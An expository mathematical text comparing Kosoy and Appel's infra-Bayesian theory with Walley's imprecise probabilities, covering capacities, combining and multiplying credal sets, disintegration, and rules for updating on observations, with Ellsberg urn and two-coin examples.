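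The simplest belief functions put all their mass on one set C, so v(A) is 1 if A contains C and 0 otherwise. Denœux (2018) describes this as knowing for sure that the truth is in C and knowing nothing else. The Choquet integral of f is the minimum of f over C. This functional is both the vacuous lower prevision relative to C and the sharp infradistribution for C.

A capacity whose only values are 0 and 1 need not give a sharp infradistribution. For example, if v is 1 for events that contain at least two of three outcomes and 0 otherwise, its Choquet integral is the median payoff, which is not concave. The payoffs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) both have a median of 1, but their average, (1/2, 1, 1/2), has a median of 1/2. But if v is 2-monotone, the intersection of any two events with value 1 also has value 1. On a finite set, the intersection C of all such events then has value 1 too, so v gives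 the sharp infradistribution for C.

The formula for belief functions expresses each one as a mixture of sharp infradistributions, but other 2-monotone capacities have no such expression. For example, suppose we know only that none of three outcomes has a probability above 1/2. Then each outcome has lower probability 0, and each pair has lower probability 1/2. This capacity v is 2-monotone, and its Choquet integral is the average of the two lowest payoffs. But v is not totally monotone, because the inclusion–exclusion formula for the three pairs gives 3/2, while v of their union is only 1.

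This infradistribution is not a mixture of other crisp ones either. Suppose it were. Each component is superadditive, and the mixture is additive over comonotonic gambles, so every component must also be additive over them. Each component therefore comes from a 2-monotone capacity, which gives each single outcome the value 0. By 2-monotonicity, the values of any two different pairs of outcomes add up to at most 1. They add up to exactly 1 in the mixture, so they must also add up to 1 in every component. Each pair then has the value 1/2 in every component, so all the components are the same.

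### Infinite sets of outcomes

Capacities fit awkwardly with infradistributions on the interval from 0 to 1, because almost all bets on events there are discontinuous.

The Choquet integral of a continuous function f depends only on the values of v on the sets where f exceeds some level t, and these sets are open. *A note on the Choquet type operators* (Gal and Niculescu, 2020) gives a version of Schmeidler's theorem for this setting. On a compact space, a monotone, comonotonically additive functional with value 1 at the constant 1 is the Choquet integral for exactly one lower continuous capacity on these open sets. Lower continuity means that the capacities of a growing sequence of sets approach the capacity of their union. The theorem gives no value for other events, such as the set of rational numbers in [0, 1].

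Without lower continuity, the capacity is not unique even on open sets. The two extensions of complete ignorance about a point in [0, 1] that we saw earlier, one of which rules out the point 1/2, give different capacities for the same functional. The one that rules out 1/2 is not lower continuous, because the sets of points more than 1/n away from 1/2 grow with n and each have value 0, but their union has value 1.

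On the natural numbers, every bet on an event is continuous, but a 2-monotone capacity v may still fail to give an infradistribution because its Choquet integral may lack compact almost-support. One example is the capacity that is 1 only for the whole set, which gives the vacuous lower prevision discussed earlier. The Choquet integral has compact almost-support exactly when v({1, …, n}) approaches 1 as n grows. This condition is sufficient because, if v({1, …, n}) ≥ 1 − ε, no distribution in the credal set has more than ε of its probability beyond n. The condition is a special case of the property that *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) calls upward continuity, another name for lower continuity.

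Destercke and Dubois warn that defining totally monotone lower probabilities on infinite sets raises "tricky mathematical problems". They mention a construction on the real line that avoids these problems by spreading the mass over closed intervals with a continuous density. The lower expectation of a bounded continuous function is the average of its minimum over a randomly chosen interval. This lower expectation is a crisp infradistribution, because a large enough bounded interval contains the randomly chosen one with probability as close to 1 as we like.

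## Extending and combining beliefs

People often have to combine partial beliefs. Two experts may give different ranges for the probability that a coin lands heads, or someone may know a little about each of two coins and want to bet on both together. Walley's theory has a rule for each case, and Kosoy and Appel worked out their own. For crisp infradistributions on finite sets, most of their rules are the same as Walley's under different names.

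### Two opinions about one coin

One expert puts the probability that a coin lands heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and another puts it between 0.5 and 0.9. Kosoy and Appel define three ways to combine the corresponding infradistributions, h₁ and h₂.

| Kosoy and Appel | Walley's theory | Credal set | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Convex combination | Averages of a member of each set | 0.45 to 0.75 |
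| Infimum | Lower envelope | Closed convex hull of the union | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Supremum | Natural extension of both experts' prices | Intersection | 0.5 to 0.6 |

A mixture gives a gamble f the value p h₁(f) + (1 − p) h₂(f). The table uses p = ½, which suits someone who thinks the experts are equally likely to be right. The infimum takes the lower of h₁(f) and h₂(f), which suits someone who knows that one expert is right but not which. Like weighted averages, lower envelopes of coherent lower previsions are always coherent, as Miranda notes.

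The supremum suits someone who trusts both experts completely. It can value a gamble more highly than either expert does. Suppose one expert guarantees that at least 30 of the 100 balls in an urn are red, and another guarantees that at least 30 are black. Each guarantee alone gives red-or-black a lower probability of 0.3, but together they give it 0.6. Kosoy and Appel's formula for the supremum is

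sup [p h₁(f₁) + (1 − p) h₂(f₂)],

where p, f₁ and f₂ range over all choices for which pf₁ + (1 − p)f₂ never pays more than f. Here we can take p = ½, let f₁ pay 2 on red and let f₂ pay 2 on black. Their average is the bet on red-or-black, and its value is ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.6. Natural extension reaches the same figure by buying one bet at each expert's price.

The supremum does not exist if the credal sets have no member in common. If the coin's second expert had said 0.7 to 0.9, someone who trusted both experts would pay 0.7 for a bet on heads and 0.4 for a bet on tails. Together the bets would cost 1.1 and pay back 1 whichever way the coin landed, a sure loss of 0.1.

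De Cooman and Troffaes (2004), in *Coherent lower previsions in systems modelling*, study the same two ways of combining experts, which they call conjunction and disjunction. In one of their problems, four sources each give an interval for an unknown parameter. When the intervals are 0.6–0.9, 0.4–0.8, 0.1–0.7 and 0–1, the intersection narrows the parameter to 0.6–0.7. In another version, the intervals are 0.6–0.8, 0.5–0.7, 0.1–0.4 and 0–1, which have no point in common. The lower envelope still exists but expresses complete ignorance between 0 and 1, because the fourth source rules nothing out.

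The infimum of infinitely many opinions can also fail to be an infradistribution. Suppose that for each natural number n, one expert is certain that the outcome is n. The lower envelope of their previsions is the vacuous lower prevision, which is coherent but not an infradistribution. Kosoy and Appel therefore require the members of an infinite family to share compact almost-supports and a bound on their Lipschitz constants.

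### Pullback and natural extension

A person may have beliefs about a coarse description of the outcome but want to bet on the details. In Ellsberg's urn, the only information about chances is that red has probability 1/3. This is a belief about a space Y with two outcomes, red and not red. Let g be the map that sends each of the three colours to its description in Y.

The pullback of an infradistribution h along g gives a gamble f on the colours the value

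sup { h(f′) : f′(g(x)) ≤ f(x) for every colour x }.

The pullback of f is the value of the best gamble f′ on the coarse description that never pays more than f. If f pays r on red and b and y on the other two colours, then f′ can pay at most r on red and at most the smaller of b and y on not red. Red has probability 1/3, so the pullback is r/3 + (2/3) × min(b, y), which is the familiar formula for the urn.

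This is a natural extension. As with the continuous gambles earlier, it gives f the highest price among the already priced gambles that never pay more than f. In the urn example, the already priced gambles are those that depend only on whether the ball is red.

Natural extension applies more widely than the pullback. If the coarse model allows a probability of up to 0.1 for green but the urn holds no green balls, natural extension discards the distributions that give green a positive probability and uses the rest. Kosoy and Appel define the pullback only when h does not depend on outcomes that g cannot reach. This condition ensures that projecting the pullback to Y recovers h.

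They also require g to be a proper map, which means that the outcomes it sends into any compact set form a compact set. A map that sends every natural number to a single point is not proper. Natural extension along it gives the vacuous lower prevision on the natural numbers, which is not an infradistribution.

### Joint models of two coins

Suppose each of two coins lands heads with probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The lower probability that they match depends on how we assume the coins are related.

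The second gamble in the table is a bet that the first coin lands tails, bought for 0.4 and refunded unless the second coin lands heads. It pays 0.6 on (tails, heads), −0.4 on (heads, heads) and 0 otherwise.

| Joint model | Counterpart in imprecise probability | Coins match | Refundable bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free product | Natural extension of the marginals | 0 | −0.24 |
| Semidirect product, first coin first | Marginal extension | 0.4 | −0.048 |
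| Independent product | Independent natural extension | 0.4 | 0 |
| (none of Kosoy and Appel's three) | Strong product | 0.48 | 0 |

The credal sets shrink from each row to the next, so the values can only stay the same or rise.

The free product contains every joint distribution whose marginals, the distributions of each coin separately, lie in the given credal sets. Kosoy and Appel define it as the supremum of two pullbacks, one from each coin. In Walley's terms, it is the natural extension of the prices for bets on each coin alone. The free product allows any dependence between the coins. For instance, (heads, tails) and (tails, heads) could each have probability ½, in which case the coins never match. Even if both coins were known to be fair, the probability of a match could be anything from 0 to 1.

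### Semidirect products and marginal extension

The semidirect product models a process in stages. It combines an infradistribution h for the first variable with an infradistribution K(x) for the second variable, given each value x of the first. Its value for a gamble f is

h(x ↦ K(x)(f(x, ·))).

We first find the worst-case value of the second stage for each x. These values form a gamble on x, which we then evaluate with h.

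*Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* attributes the same construction to Walley. In that paper's statement of his marginal extension theorem, applying a lower prevision for the first variable to the conditional lower previsions for the second gives the smallest coherent joint model that agrees with both. Miranda and de Cooman generalised the theorem to any finite number of stages in 2007, and *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) uses their version.

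For the two coins, K(x) is the same whether the first coin lands heads or tails. Kosoy and Appel call this special case the direct product. The coins match if the second lands heads after heads, or tails after tails. The second coin's lower probability is 0.4 for heads and 0.4 for tails, so the first stage takes the lower expectation of a constant 0.4. The lower probability that the coins match is therefore 0.4.

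For the refundable bet, the second stage is worth −0.4 × 0.6 = −0.24 after heads and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 after tails. In the worst case the first coin lands heads with probability 0.6, so the bet is worth

0.6 × (−0.24) + 0.4 × 0.24 = −0.048.

The order in which we value the coins matters. If we value the second coin first, the bet is worth 0. When the second coin lands heads, the bet on tails costs exactly its lower probability of 0.4, and when the second coin lands tails, the buyer gets a refund.

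This happens because the direct product makes the first coin irrelevant to the second but does not make the second irrelevant to the first. In the worst case, the second coin has a 0.6 chance of heads after heads and a 0.4 chance after tails. Seeing heads on the second coin then raises the probability that the first landed heads from 0.6 to 9/13, about 0.69.

In an example from Miranda, a first ball comes from an urn with one red and one green ball. Its colour decides which of two other urns the second ball comes from, and each of these holds two green balls, one red and two of unknown colour. Learning the first colour doesn't change our beliefs about the second, because we have the same information about both urns. But learning that the second ball is green changes the probability that the first was green from exactly 1/2 to anything between 1/3 and 2/3. In *Forward Irrelevance*, De Cooman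 and Miranda study this one-way assumption for sequences of variables, where earlier results are assumed to be irrelevant to later ones.

On infinite sets, the semidirect product requires the second stage to vary continuously with the first. Suppose we draw a number between 0 and 1, and a coin lands heads if the number is below ½ and tails otherwise. The second-stage value of a bet on heads jumps from 1 to 0 at ½, so an infradistribution on the numbers is not defined for it. Walley's gambles may be discontinuous, so his theorem does not require this continuity.

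### Independence in both directions

If the coins are independent, learning the result of either one should not change our beliefs about the other. Kosoy and Appel's independent product contains every joint distribution in which each coin has a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, given either result for the other coin.

Walley calls two variables epistemically independent if learning the value of either doesn't change a person's prices for bets on the other. The independent natural extension is the least committal joint model with this property and the given marginals. Walley defined it for two variables, and *Independent Natural Extension* (de Cooman, Miranda and Zaffalon, 2011) extended it to any finite number of variables, each with finitely many values.

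For the two coins, the independent product and the independent natural extension are the same. Any epistemically independent model with these marginals must satisfy Kosoy and Appel's conditions, because a conditional probability outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6 would change the price of some bet. The set of all distributions that satisfy the conditions is also epistemically independent. It contains the ordinary product of every pair of allowed distributions, so after either result for one coin, the other coin's probability of heads can still take exactly the values from 0.4 to 0.6. It is therefore the largest epistemically independent set with these marginals, so it has the smallest lower prevision.

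The independent product gives the refundable bet a value of 0 because the probability of tails on the first coin is still at least 0.4 after the second lands heads. But the product does not raise the lower probability of a match. If each matching result has probability 0.2 and each non-matching result has probability 0.3, every conditional probability of heads is 0.4 or 0.6, so the set includes this distribution, under which the coins match with probability 0.4.

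With three or more coins, one can require that learning some results leaves beliefs unchanged about each remaining coin separately, or about all the remaining coins together. De Cooman and colleagues proved that the least committal model is the same under both requirements.

On infinite sets, whether this model exists depends on how coherence is defined for conditional prices. *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* (2017) uses Peter Williams's definition, under which the model always exists. Walley's definition is stricter because it also requires conglomerability, which means that a gamble is acceptable if it is acceptable given each event in a partition, even an infinite one.

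### The strong product

In the distribution with a 0.4 chance of a match, the coins are correlated, which is impossible if each coin has a fixed probability of heads and nothing connects the tosses. The strong product excludes such distributions by allowing only products of a distribution for each coin, and mixtures of those products. If the coins land heads with probabilities p and q, they match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is lowest when one probability is 0.4 and the other is 0.6, which gives 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48.

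De Cooman and colleagues argue that this model suits fewer situations than its frequent use suggests. It assumes that a true but unknown joint distribution exists and that the variables are independent under it. An expert who says that one quantity tells her nothing about another may not have such a distribution in mind, and the strong product would then give conclusions that go beyond what she said. But for two physical coins the assumption is reasonable, and the independent product's figure of 0.4 is needlessly cautious.

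The strong product also allows every combination of marginal distributions. Miranda describes two urns, each with one red ball, one green ball and a third ball that is red or green. We know that the third ball has the same colour in both urns, but not which colour. If we draw one ball from each urn, the probability that their colours match is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9 in either case. The strong product also allows the third balls to have different colours, so its lower probability of a match is 4/9.

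### When does the independent product factorise?

Under an ordinary product distribution, the expectation of f(x)g(y) is the expectation of f times the expectation of g. Kosoy and Appel published the same rule for the independent product of two crisp infradistributions, ψ and φ:

(ψ × φ)(fg) = ψ(f) φ(g).

They stated the rule for all real-valued functions, but it fails for some negative ones. Let f be the constant −1 and g a bet that pays 1 if the second coin lands heads. The product fg loses 1 on heads, so its lower value is −0.6, but the rule gives −1 × 0.4 = −0.4. Multiplying by a negative number turns the best case into the worst, so the correct calculation uses the upper probability of heads, 0.6, instead of the lower probability, 0.4.

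The rule can be repaired when g is never negative. Given any value of y, the conditional expectation of f is at least ψ(f), so the expectation of fg is at least that of ψ(f)g. An ordinary product of the worst distribution for f and the worst distribution for ψ(f)g attains this bound. Hence

(ψ × φ)(fg) = φ(ψ(f) g).

If ψ(f) is also non-negative, we can factor it out, which gives the published rule. In particular, the rule holds whenever rewards lie between 0 and 1.

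It is not enough for both lower values to be non-negative. Suppose f pays 0.6 if the first coin lands heads and −0.4 if it lands tails, and g does the same for the second coin. Each has a lower value of 0. But under the correlated distribution with a 0.4 chance of a match, fg has an expectation of

0.2 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.16 − 0.6 × 0.24 = −0.04.

For non-negative functions, the published rule also holds for the direct and strong products, so it does not distinguish them from the independent product. The repaired rule is more informative because it allows negative f. In the refundable bet, f pays 0.6 on tails and −0.4 on heads, and its lower value is 0. Let g be the bet on heads for the second coin. The repaired rule gives fg a lower value of 0, which is correct for the independent and strong products, but the direct product with the first coin first gives −0.048. De Cooman and colleagues prove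 that, under mild conditions, the independent natural extension is the least committal model satisfying a strong form of factorisation.

### Products outside the crisp case

Infima, pullbacks, and mixtures of two infradistributions do not require C-additivity. A supremum must still meet the normalisation conditions, so the intersection must contain an a-measure with b = 0 and one with λ + b = 1. Products need more care because, without C-additivity, combining two variables can change our beliefs about one of them.

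For a gamble that depends only on the first variable, the second stage of a semidirect product evaluates a constant. If K(x)(c) = c for every constant c, this stage changes nothing, so the joint model keeps the original marginal h. As we saw earlier, that condition is equivalent to C-additivity.

Suppose instead that the first coin is fair and that the infradistribution for the second comes from the a-measures (ν, 0) and (½ν, ½), where ν is the distribution of a fair coin. Under this infradistribution, the constant 3 has a value of only ½ × 3 + ½ = 2. A gamble that pays 3 if the first coin lands heads is worth 1.5 under the first coin's distribution, but only ½ × 2 = 1 under the semidirect product. A direct product preserves both marginals if both infradistributions are C-additive.

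The free product can instead raise the values that a marginal assigns. A joint measure has the same total mass as each of its marginals. In the example, the first coin allows only measures of mass 1, so no joint measure can have ½ν as its second marginal, and (½ν, ½) is excluded. The free product therefore values the constant 3 at 3, although the second coin's infradistribution valued it at 2. Kosoy and Appel proved that free products never lower the values of either marginal, and that they leave them unchanged if both infradistributions are C-additive.

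C-additivity also guarantees that one can continue a semidirect product through infinitely many stages, which an agent must do to model an endless history of observations. Appel and Kosoy did not know whether C-additivity was necessary for this.

### Taking a joint model apart

We can split any ordinary joint distribution into the distribution of one variable and the conditional distributions of the other given the first, then multiply them to recover the original. This is called disintegration, and it generally fails for sets of distributions.

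Suppose we describe a draw from Ellsberg's urn in two stages, first by whether the ball is yellow and then by its exact colour. The probability of "not yellow" is 1/3 + q, which ranges from 1/3 to 1. Given that the ball is not yellow, the probability of red is (1/3)/(1/3 + q), which also ranges from 1/3 to 1. If we rebuild the joint model from these two ranges with a semidirect product, the lower probability of red is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 and the upper probability is 1, although we know the probability is exactly 1/3.

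The two ranges leave out the link between the stages. If the urn has fewer yellow balls, it has more black ones, so red balls make up a smaller share of those that are not yellow. The probability of drawing a ball that is not yellow, times the probability that such a ball is red, is always 1/3. The semidirect product lets each probability take its lowest value regardless of the other.

If we instead split the draw by first asking whether the ball is red, we recover the original lower prevision. The answer is yes with probability exactly 1/3, and given that the ball is not red, black can have any probability from 0 to 1. The semidirect product of these two stages gives r/3 + (2/3) × min(b, y).

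The independent product of the two coins also fails to disintegrate. The first coin's probability of heads ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and so does the second's, whichever way the first lands. Rebuilding from these ranges gives the direct product, which lowers the value of the refundable bet from 0 to −0.048.

Škulj found the same problem in random processes that move between states. His example has two states and uses two joint distributions for the current and next states, together with their mixtures. Under all of these distributions, the probability that the next state is the first state lies between 0.4 and 0.5. Combining the current-state distribution from one of the two joint distributions with the transition probabilities from the other gives about 0.39, which is below that range. Škulj therefore describes such processes by sets of joint distributions, which can express more than separate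 sets of starting and transition probabilities.

Kosoy and Appel proved that every crisp infradistribution on a pair of variables has a smallest enlargement that disintegrates. For finitely many outcomes, this enlargement is the semidirect product of the marginal and conditional credal sets, as in the urn example.

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider call a set of distributions rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by combining the marginal of one member with conditionals from any members. In Walley's terms, the set's lower prevision equals the marginal extension of its marginal and conditionals. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) identifies this equality with dynamic consistency, because valuing a gamble in stages then gives the same result as valuing it all at once.

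Whether a credal set is rectangular depends on the order in which information arrives. The urn's credal set is rectangular for someone who first learns whether the ball is red, but not for someone who first learns whether it is yellow. Enlarging the set to make it rectangular in the second case changes the maximin choices. The lower probabilities become 1/9 for red, 0 for black, 0 for black-or-yellow and 1/3 for red-or-yellow. Under maximin, betting on red is still better than betting on black, but betting on red-or-yellow is now better than betting on black-or-yellow, so Ellsberg's pattern disappears.

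## Updating on an observation

Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn and tells us it is not yellow. A Bayesian with a single distribution applies Bayes' rule. With a set of distributions there are several ways to update, and Walley chose one while Kosoy and Appel chose another. The two theories can therefore give different results after an observation even if they started from the same credal set.

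### Called-off bets

Let A be the event we observe, and let 1_A equal 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise. The conditional lower prevision L(f|A) is the highest price a person would pay for f after learning that A had happened and nothing more. Walley links it to the person's present prices through called-off bets. Someone who buys f for μ, and gets the money back if A doesn't happen, holds the gamble 1_A(f − μ). By superadditivity,

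L(1_A(f − μ)) ≥ L(1_A(f − μ − δ)) + δL(A),

so raising the price by δ lowers the value of this gamble by at least δL(A). If L(A) is positive, exactly one price μ makes the value zero:

L(1_A(f − μ)) = 0.

This equation is the generalised Bayes rule, and its solution is L(f|A). The rule is equivalent to conditioning every distribution in the credal set on A. The inequality L(1_A(f − μ)) ≥ 0 means that E_p(1_A f) ≥ μp(A) for every p in the set, so μ cannot exceed the conditional expectation of f under any of them. The largest μ that satisfies the inequality is therefore the minimum of these conditional expectations.

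In the urn example, A is the event "not yellow". A called-off bet on red, bought for μ, pays 1 − μ on red, −μ on black and 0 on yellow. Its lower prevision is (1 − μ)/3 − 2μ/3 = 1/3 − μ, which is zero at μ = 1/3, so the updated price is 1/3. For a called-off bet on black, the lower prevision is −μ/3, so the updated price is 0. After the update, red therefore has a probability between 1/3 and 1, and black between 0 and 2/3.

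If L(A) = 0, the equation can have many solutions. Suppose we also toss a fair coin, independently of the draw, and then learn A, that the ball is black. The urn may contain no black balls, so A had lower probability 0, and every price from 0 to ½ for a bet on heads satisfies the equation. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* describes two ways to choose among the solutions. Natural extension takes the most cautious price, 0, which leaves us completely ignorant about a coin we know to be fair. Regular extension conditions only the distributions that give A a positive probability, and keeps the price at ½.

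The words "and nothing more" matter too. In an example from the same paper, a patient has a 99% chance of being healthy with a negative test result and a 1% chance of being ill with a positive one, but the result goes missing. If we don't know why results go missing, the probability of illness could be anything from 0 to 1, so we can't conclude that it is still 1%. For example, if the laboratory loses only positive results, the patient is certainly ill. This problem doesn't arise with the urn because our informant always says whether the ball is yellow.

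### The infra-Bayesian update

Kosoy and Appel's rule needs one more input, the off-event utility g, which says what the agent receives where A does not happen. Write ⟨f, g⟩ for the gamble that pays f on A and g elsewhere. The updated value of f is

h_g(f) = (h⟨f, g⟩ − h⟨0, g⟩) / (h⟨1, g⟩ − h⟨0, g⟩).

The subtraction and division are the normalisation described earlier. If h is an ordinary expectation, g adds the same amount to every term and cancels, which leaves Bayes' rule. In a worst-case expectation, g need not cancel, because the payoffs outside A affect which distribution is worst.

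Let s be the denominator. Appel describes it as the amount of value at stake in A, given what happens elsewhere. The update turns each a-measure (m, b) into

(m_A / s, [b + m(1_{not A} g) − h⟨0, g⟩] / s),

where m_A is m without its mass outside A. The mass outside A has not simply vanished. Its expected payoff, m(1_{not A} g), has moved into the constant term. Taking the lowest value of f over the new a-measures gives the formula for h_g(f).

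In the urn example, yellow is the only outcome outside A. If yellow pays 0, then h⟨0, g⟩ = 0 and s = 1/3, so the update removes the mass on yellow and multiplies the rest by 3. If yellow pays 1, h⟨0, g⟩ is still 0, because the worst case is an urn with no yellow balls, but s = 1. Here the update turns the probability of 2/3 that μ_Y gives yellow into a constant of 2/3.

| Yellow pays | (μ_B, 0) becomes | (μ_Y, 0) becomes | Value of r on red and b on black |
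|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ((1, 2), 0) | ((1, 0), 0) | r + 2 min(b, 0) |
| 1 | ((1/3, 2/3), 0) | ((1/3, 0), 2/3) | r/3 + (2/3) min(b, 1) |

If g = 0 and no payoff is negative, the value is r, as if the ball were certainly red. If g = 1 and no payoff is above 1, the value is r/3 + 2b/3, as if red had probability 1/3 and black 2/3.

Neither result is crisp once we allow all bounded payoffs. A crisp infradistribution assigns every constant payoff c the value c, but the first update assigns −3 to a guaranteed loss of 1, and the second assigns 5/3 to a guaranteed gain of 3. The first is homogeneous and the second is cohomogeneous.

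For payoffs between 0 and 1, the August completion reduces each update to a single distribution. In the first row, ((1, 2), 0) is ((1, 0), 0) with extra mass on black, so it is redundant. In the second row, ((1/3, 0), 2/3) is ((1/3, 2/3), 0) with a mass of 2/3 moved from black to the constant, so it is redundant. The December completion keeps both a-measures in each row as minimal points.

Kosoy and Appel also cover the case where an outcome ω produces the observation only with some probability ℓ(ω). They then replace ⟨f, g⟩ by ℓf + (1 − ℓ)g. On infinite sets, ℓ must be continuous. An agent with an infradistribution on [0, 1] therefore cannot update on the exact observation that a number is below ½, but it can update on a measurement whose probability of reading "low" falls continuously near ½.

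### Keeping both of Ellsberg's plans

Suppose we choose between red and black after learning that the ball isn't yellow, but know beforehand what a yellow ball would pay. If yellow pays 0, choosing in advance between red and black amounts to Ellsberg's first choice. If yellow pays 1, it amounts to his second choice, between red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow. The table gives the maximin values of red and black, in that order.

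| | Yellow pays 0 | Yellow pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 1/3 and 0 | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| After the infra-Bayesian update | 1 and 0 | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| After Walley's update | 1/3 and 0 | 1/3 and 0 |

The infra-Bayesian agent keeps both plans. An agent that combines Walley's rule with maximin picks red both times. In the second case, it abandons a plan that guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning for one that guarantees only 1/3.

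The infra-Bayesian result is general. Rearranging the definition of the update gives

h⟨f, g⟩ = h⟨0, g⟩ + s h_g(f).

Because h⟨0, g⟩ and s do not depend on f, if s is positive then h⟨f, g⟩ ≥ h⟨f′, g⟩ exactly when h_g(f) ≥ h_g(f′). The agent is therefore dynamically consistent, meaning that it ranks its options on A after the observation just as it ranked the corresponding plans before it. The proof does not use crispness or concavity.

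If s = 0, we cannot normalise, so the update is undefined, though there is then no ranking of payoffs between 0 and 1 to preserve. This happens with g = 0 if we learn that the ball is black, because black has lower probability 0. With g = 1, the update on black is defined, because s is the upper probability of black, 2/3.

The denominator s also replaces the likelihood when an agent has several hypotheses. Suppose the agent gives weight ½ to Ellsberg's urn and ½ to an urn with exactly 30 balls of each colour. Updating the mixture multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its s and then rescales the weights. With g = 0, the values of s are 1/3 and 2/3, so observing "not yellow" raises the known urn's weight to 2/3. With g = 1, they are 1 and 2/3, so the same observation raises the weight of Ellsberg's urn to 3/5. Which hypothesis the observation supports therefore depends on the value g gives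 to yellow.

### Why g must be known and fixed

The agent has to remember what it would have received in circumstances it now knows did not occur. If yellow pays 1 but the agent updates with g = 0, it picks red and makes the same mistake as Walley's rule with maximin. Two agents who start with the same credal set and make the same observation can end up with different infradistributions if they hold different bets on yellow, so an updated infradistribution reflects the agent's bets as well as its beliefs about the ball.

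The identity compares only plans with the same payoffs outside A. An agent that must also decide what to do if A doesn't happen can first choose the best complete plan, then use that plan's payoffs outside A as g. The plan's choice on A will still be best after the update, since a better choice there would have improved the whole plan. But the agent must work out at least the payoffs outside A before it updates.

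Updating is more complicated if the choice itself affects how likely A is. In the Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver rescues someone from the desert only after predicting that they will pay later. Suppose the prediction is right 99% of the time, death is worth 0, rescue followed by payment is worth 0.4, and rescue without payment is worth 0.5. A policy of paying has an expected value of 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. But once rescued, someone who simply conditions on being alive compares 0.4 with 0.5 and refuses.

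An infra-Bayesian agent keeps separate a-measures for the two policies. Updating on the rescue with g = 0 leaves a mass of 0.99 for paying and 0.01 for refusing, so the agent pays. This works only if the agent rescales the a-measures for both policies by the same factor, because dividing each by its own mass would bring back the comparison of 0.4 with 0.5.

### Dividing lower or upper probabilities

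For a crisp infradistribution with g = 0, the update is

h_0(f) = L(1_A f) / L(A).

If L(A) is positive, this is non-negative exactly when every distribution in the credal set gives f a non-negative conditional expectation. Walley's rule accepts f under the same condition, so the two rules accept the same gambles. They agree because a called-off bet pays 0 outside A, as g does.

The two updates can still rank those gambles differently. The g = 0 update conditions each distribution p on A and scales the result by λ = p(A)/L(A). In the urn, λ is 3 for μ_B and 1 for μ_Y, because "not yellow" is three times as likely under μ_B, which has no yellow balls, as under μ_Y. Walley's rule gives every conditional distribution a total mass of 1, which discards these relative likelihoods.

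Suppose yellow pays 0, and we can exchange the bet on red for a payment of 0.5 that we receive if the ball is not yellow. Before the draw, the bet is worth 1/3 and the payment 1/6. Once we learn that the ball is not yellow, they are worth 1 and 0.5 under the g = 0 update, so we still prefer the bet. Under Walley's rule they are worth 1/3 and 0.5, so with maximin we would exchange the bet for the payment. Walley's rule with maximin can therefore reverse a preference we had before the draw, even when both options pay 0 on yellow.

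With g = 1, the gamble ⟨f, 1⟩ equals 1 − 1_A(1 − f). Substituting this into the update and using conjugacy gives

h_1(f) = 1 − U(1_A(1 − f)) / U(A).

After the update, the upper probability of an event B is U(A ∩ B)/U(A). This is Dempster's rule of conditioning from Dempster–Shafer theory. In the urn's belief function, ruling out yellow moves the whole mass of 2/3 from {black, yellow} to {black}.

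*Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs* (Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey, 2009) compares these two rules and Walley's as ways of updating a capacity v. Here Aᶜ is the event that A does not happen.

| Rule | Updated capacity of B | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, g = 0 | v(A ∩ B) / v(A) | 1 | 0 |
| Dempster–Shafer, g = 1 | [v(B ∪ Aᶜ) − v(Aᶜ)] / [1 − v(Aᶜ)] | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Generalised Bayes | v(A ∩ B) / [v(A ∩ B) + 1 − v(B ∪ Aᶜ)] | 1/3 | 0 |

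If v is 2-monotone, the last formula gives the lowest conditional probability. The conditional probability is lowest when A ∩ B is as improbable as possible and the rest of A is as probable as possible. The second condition means that B ∪ Aᶜ is as improbable as possible. Since A ∩ B lies inside B ∪ Aᶜ, 2-monotonicity ensures that a single distribution can meet both conditions.

Eichberger and colleagues favour the generalised Bayes rule because it preserves a person's attitude to uncertainty. They consider capacities that combine a probability distribution with some weight on the best outcome and some on the worst. The generalised Bayes rule keeps the balance between these two weights, while the optimistic rule shifts their total to the best outcome and the Dempster–Shafer rule shifts it to the worst.

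Part of this contrast disappears for infradistributions. With three or more outcomes, only the versions with no weight on the best outcome are 2-monotone, and the generalised Bayes and Dempster–Shafer rules agree for those versions. Suppose we give π weight 0.8 and the worst outcome weight 0.2, and then observe an event that has probability 0.25 under π. Both rules raise the weight on the worst outcome to 0.2/(0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2) = 0.5.

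With g = 0 the doubt about π falls to 0, so we trust π completely. Before the observation, the worst case was that all the doubtful 20% lay outside A, and the observation rules that out. Appel criticises g = 0 for this kind of behaviour, because it lets the distributions that gave the observation the lowest probability determine the values. Appel considers g = 1 more sensible for an agent that doesn't care what happens outside A, because it favours the distributions that made the observation likely.

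### Gilboa and Schmeidler's rules

Economists studied updates with a chosen payoff outside the event long before the infra-Bayesian posts. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* appeared 27 years earlier, in 1993, and Zimper's *Half empty, half full and the possibility of agreeing to disagree* (2007) states their definition formally. To compare two options after learning A, the person fixes payoffs g outside A, attaches them to both options, and ranks the results by the original preferences. In the notation used here, the person prefers f to f′ after learning A exactly when they previously preferred ⟨f, g⟩ to ⟨f′, g⟩. The infra-Bayesian update gives the same ranking by the consistency identity, so the two families are the same as rules for ranking options.

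Gilboa and Schmeidler interpret g psychologically. If g is the worst possible payoff, the person is happy that A happened, as if anything else would have been a disaster, and they call the rule optimistic. If g is the best possible payoff, the person is disappointed by A, and they call the rule pessimistic. Zimper treats both as biases in learning, and shows that people with the same prior and the same information can knowingly end up with different beliefs if they use different rules. For Kosoy and Appel, g is what the agent would actually have received if A had not happened, so someone who would have won nothing from a yellow ball isn't biased in being glad that the ball is not yellow.

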